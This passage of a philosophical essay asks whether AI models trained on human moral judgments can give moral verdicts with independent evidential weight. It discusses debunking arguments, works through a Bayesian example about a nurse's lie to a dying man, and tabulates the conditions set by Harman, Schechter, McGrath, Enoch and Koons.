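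But Dale and Saad doubt that a model could learn to make such corrections by imitating people, because most people have never thought about debunking arguments and the experts disagree. Feedback has the same weakness, because the raters would have to judge whether the model had answered a difficult philosophical argument well. A model that learned to reject some tribal attitudes might go too far and also reject the special importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad prefer models that change their values too little rather than too much, and that ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action.

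Dale and Saad give an example in which these problems remain even though moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would believe after fully informed reflection, and someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up this belief on learning how it evolved, then the belief is false on that view, and a model that copied it would also be mistaken.

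Feedback training resembles the pill more closely than evolution does, because developers design it to produce certain verdicts. But learning that a pill caused a belief is no reason to give up the belief if a botanist made the pill and would have made a different one had baobabs grown elsewhere. Similarly, training on human judgments discredits a model's verdicts only if those judgments depend neither on the moral facts nor on anything correlated with them.

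### When a model agrees about a hard case

Suppose a dying man asks a nurse whether his daughter is on her way. The nurse knows that the daughter died that morning, but says yes. A user is 70% sure that the lie was permissible, and a model agrees. Whether she should become more confident depends on what she has already taken into account, which we can call J:

new odds = old odds × P(verdict | permissible, J) / P(verdict | wrong, J)

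If she already knows what most people who have written about such lies think, and the model only reports the majority view, the two probabilities are equal. Counting the model's agreement as further evidence would then mean counting the same people twice.

If she doesn't know what they think, the model's answer can tell her something. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that most writers accept such a lie if it is permissible, and a 0.4 chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that the model reports the majority view correctly 90% of the time. Then:

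P(model says "permissible" | permissible) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

P(model says "permissible" | wrong) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

Her confidence should rise from 70% to about 76%. The verdict is a useful summary, but all of its evidential force comes from the human judgments it summarizes. If those judgments didn't vary with whether such lies are permissible, both 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.5, and the model's agreement shouldn't change her confidence.

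A model can provide new evidence without special access to moral facts. It might find a survey in which most terminally ill patients said they would want the truth in such a situation. McGrath calls this indirect confirmation, because it supports a moral claim by supporting a non-moral claim that the moral one rests on. The model might also point out that the user condemned a doctor last week for a very similar lie. She can check both herself, so she doesn't need to trust the model's moral judgment.

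For the verdict itself to carry independent weight, something further has to be true, and what that is depends on the view of the epistemic premise:

| View | What would give the verdict independent weight |
|---|---|
| Harman's premise | The act's moral status helps explain the verdict by some route other than the human judgments already counted |
| Schechter's version, with some moral facts as evidence | The verdict follows from those facts by a step the user had missed |
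| McGrath's view of confirmation | The model is more likely to condemn an act if it is wrong, even allowing for the judgments already counted |
| Enoch's argument | The argument supports only the belief that there is an answer, so the model's reliability needs separate support |
| Koons's defence | People who rely on such verdicts live together better than people who don't |

If moral facts explain nothing, no verdict can meet Harman's condition. McGrath's condition could still hold if a third factor, such as suffering, affected the model's verdicts and also helped make acts wrong. A model that learned from measurements of animals' pain, as well as from what people say about animals, might respond to suffering independently of what people say.

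To find out whether a model met McGrath's condition, researchers would need to check its record on cases whose answers they already knew. Easy cases wouldn't be enough, because a model that only repeats popular opinion would also get them right. A model that condemned slavery despite learning from text that mostly accepted it would have a better record. Someone who was sure that slavery was wrong, and that the model hadn't just anticipated later opinion, could then give some weight to its judgment on an open question such as factory farming, much as Ted gives weight to Fred's conduct.
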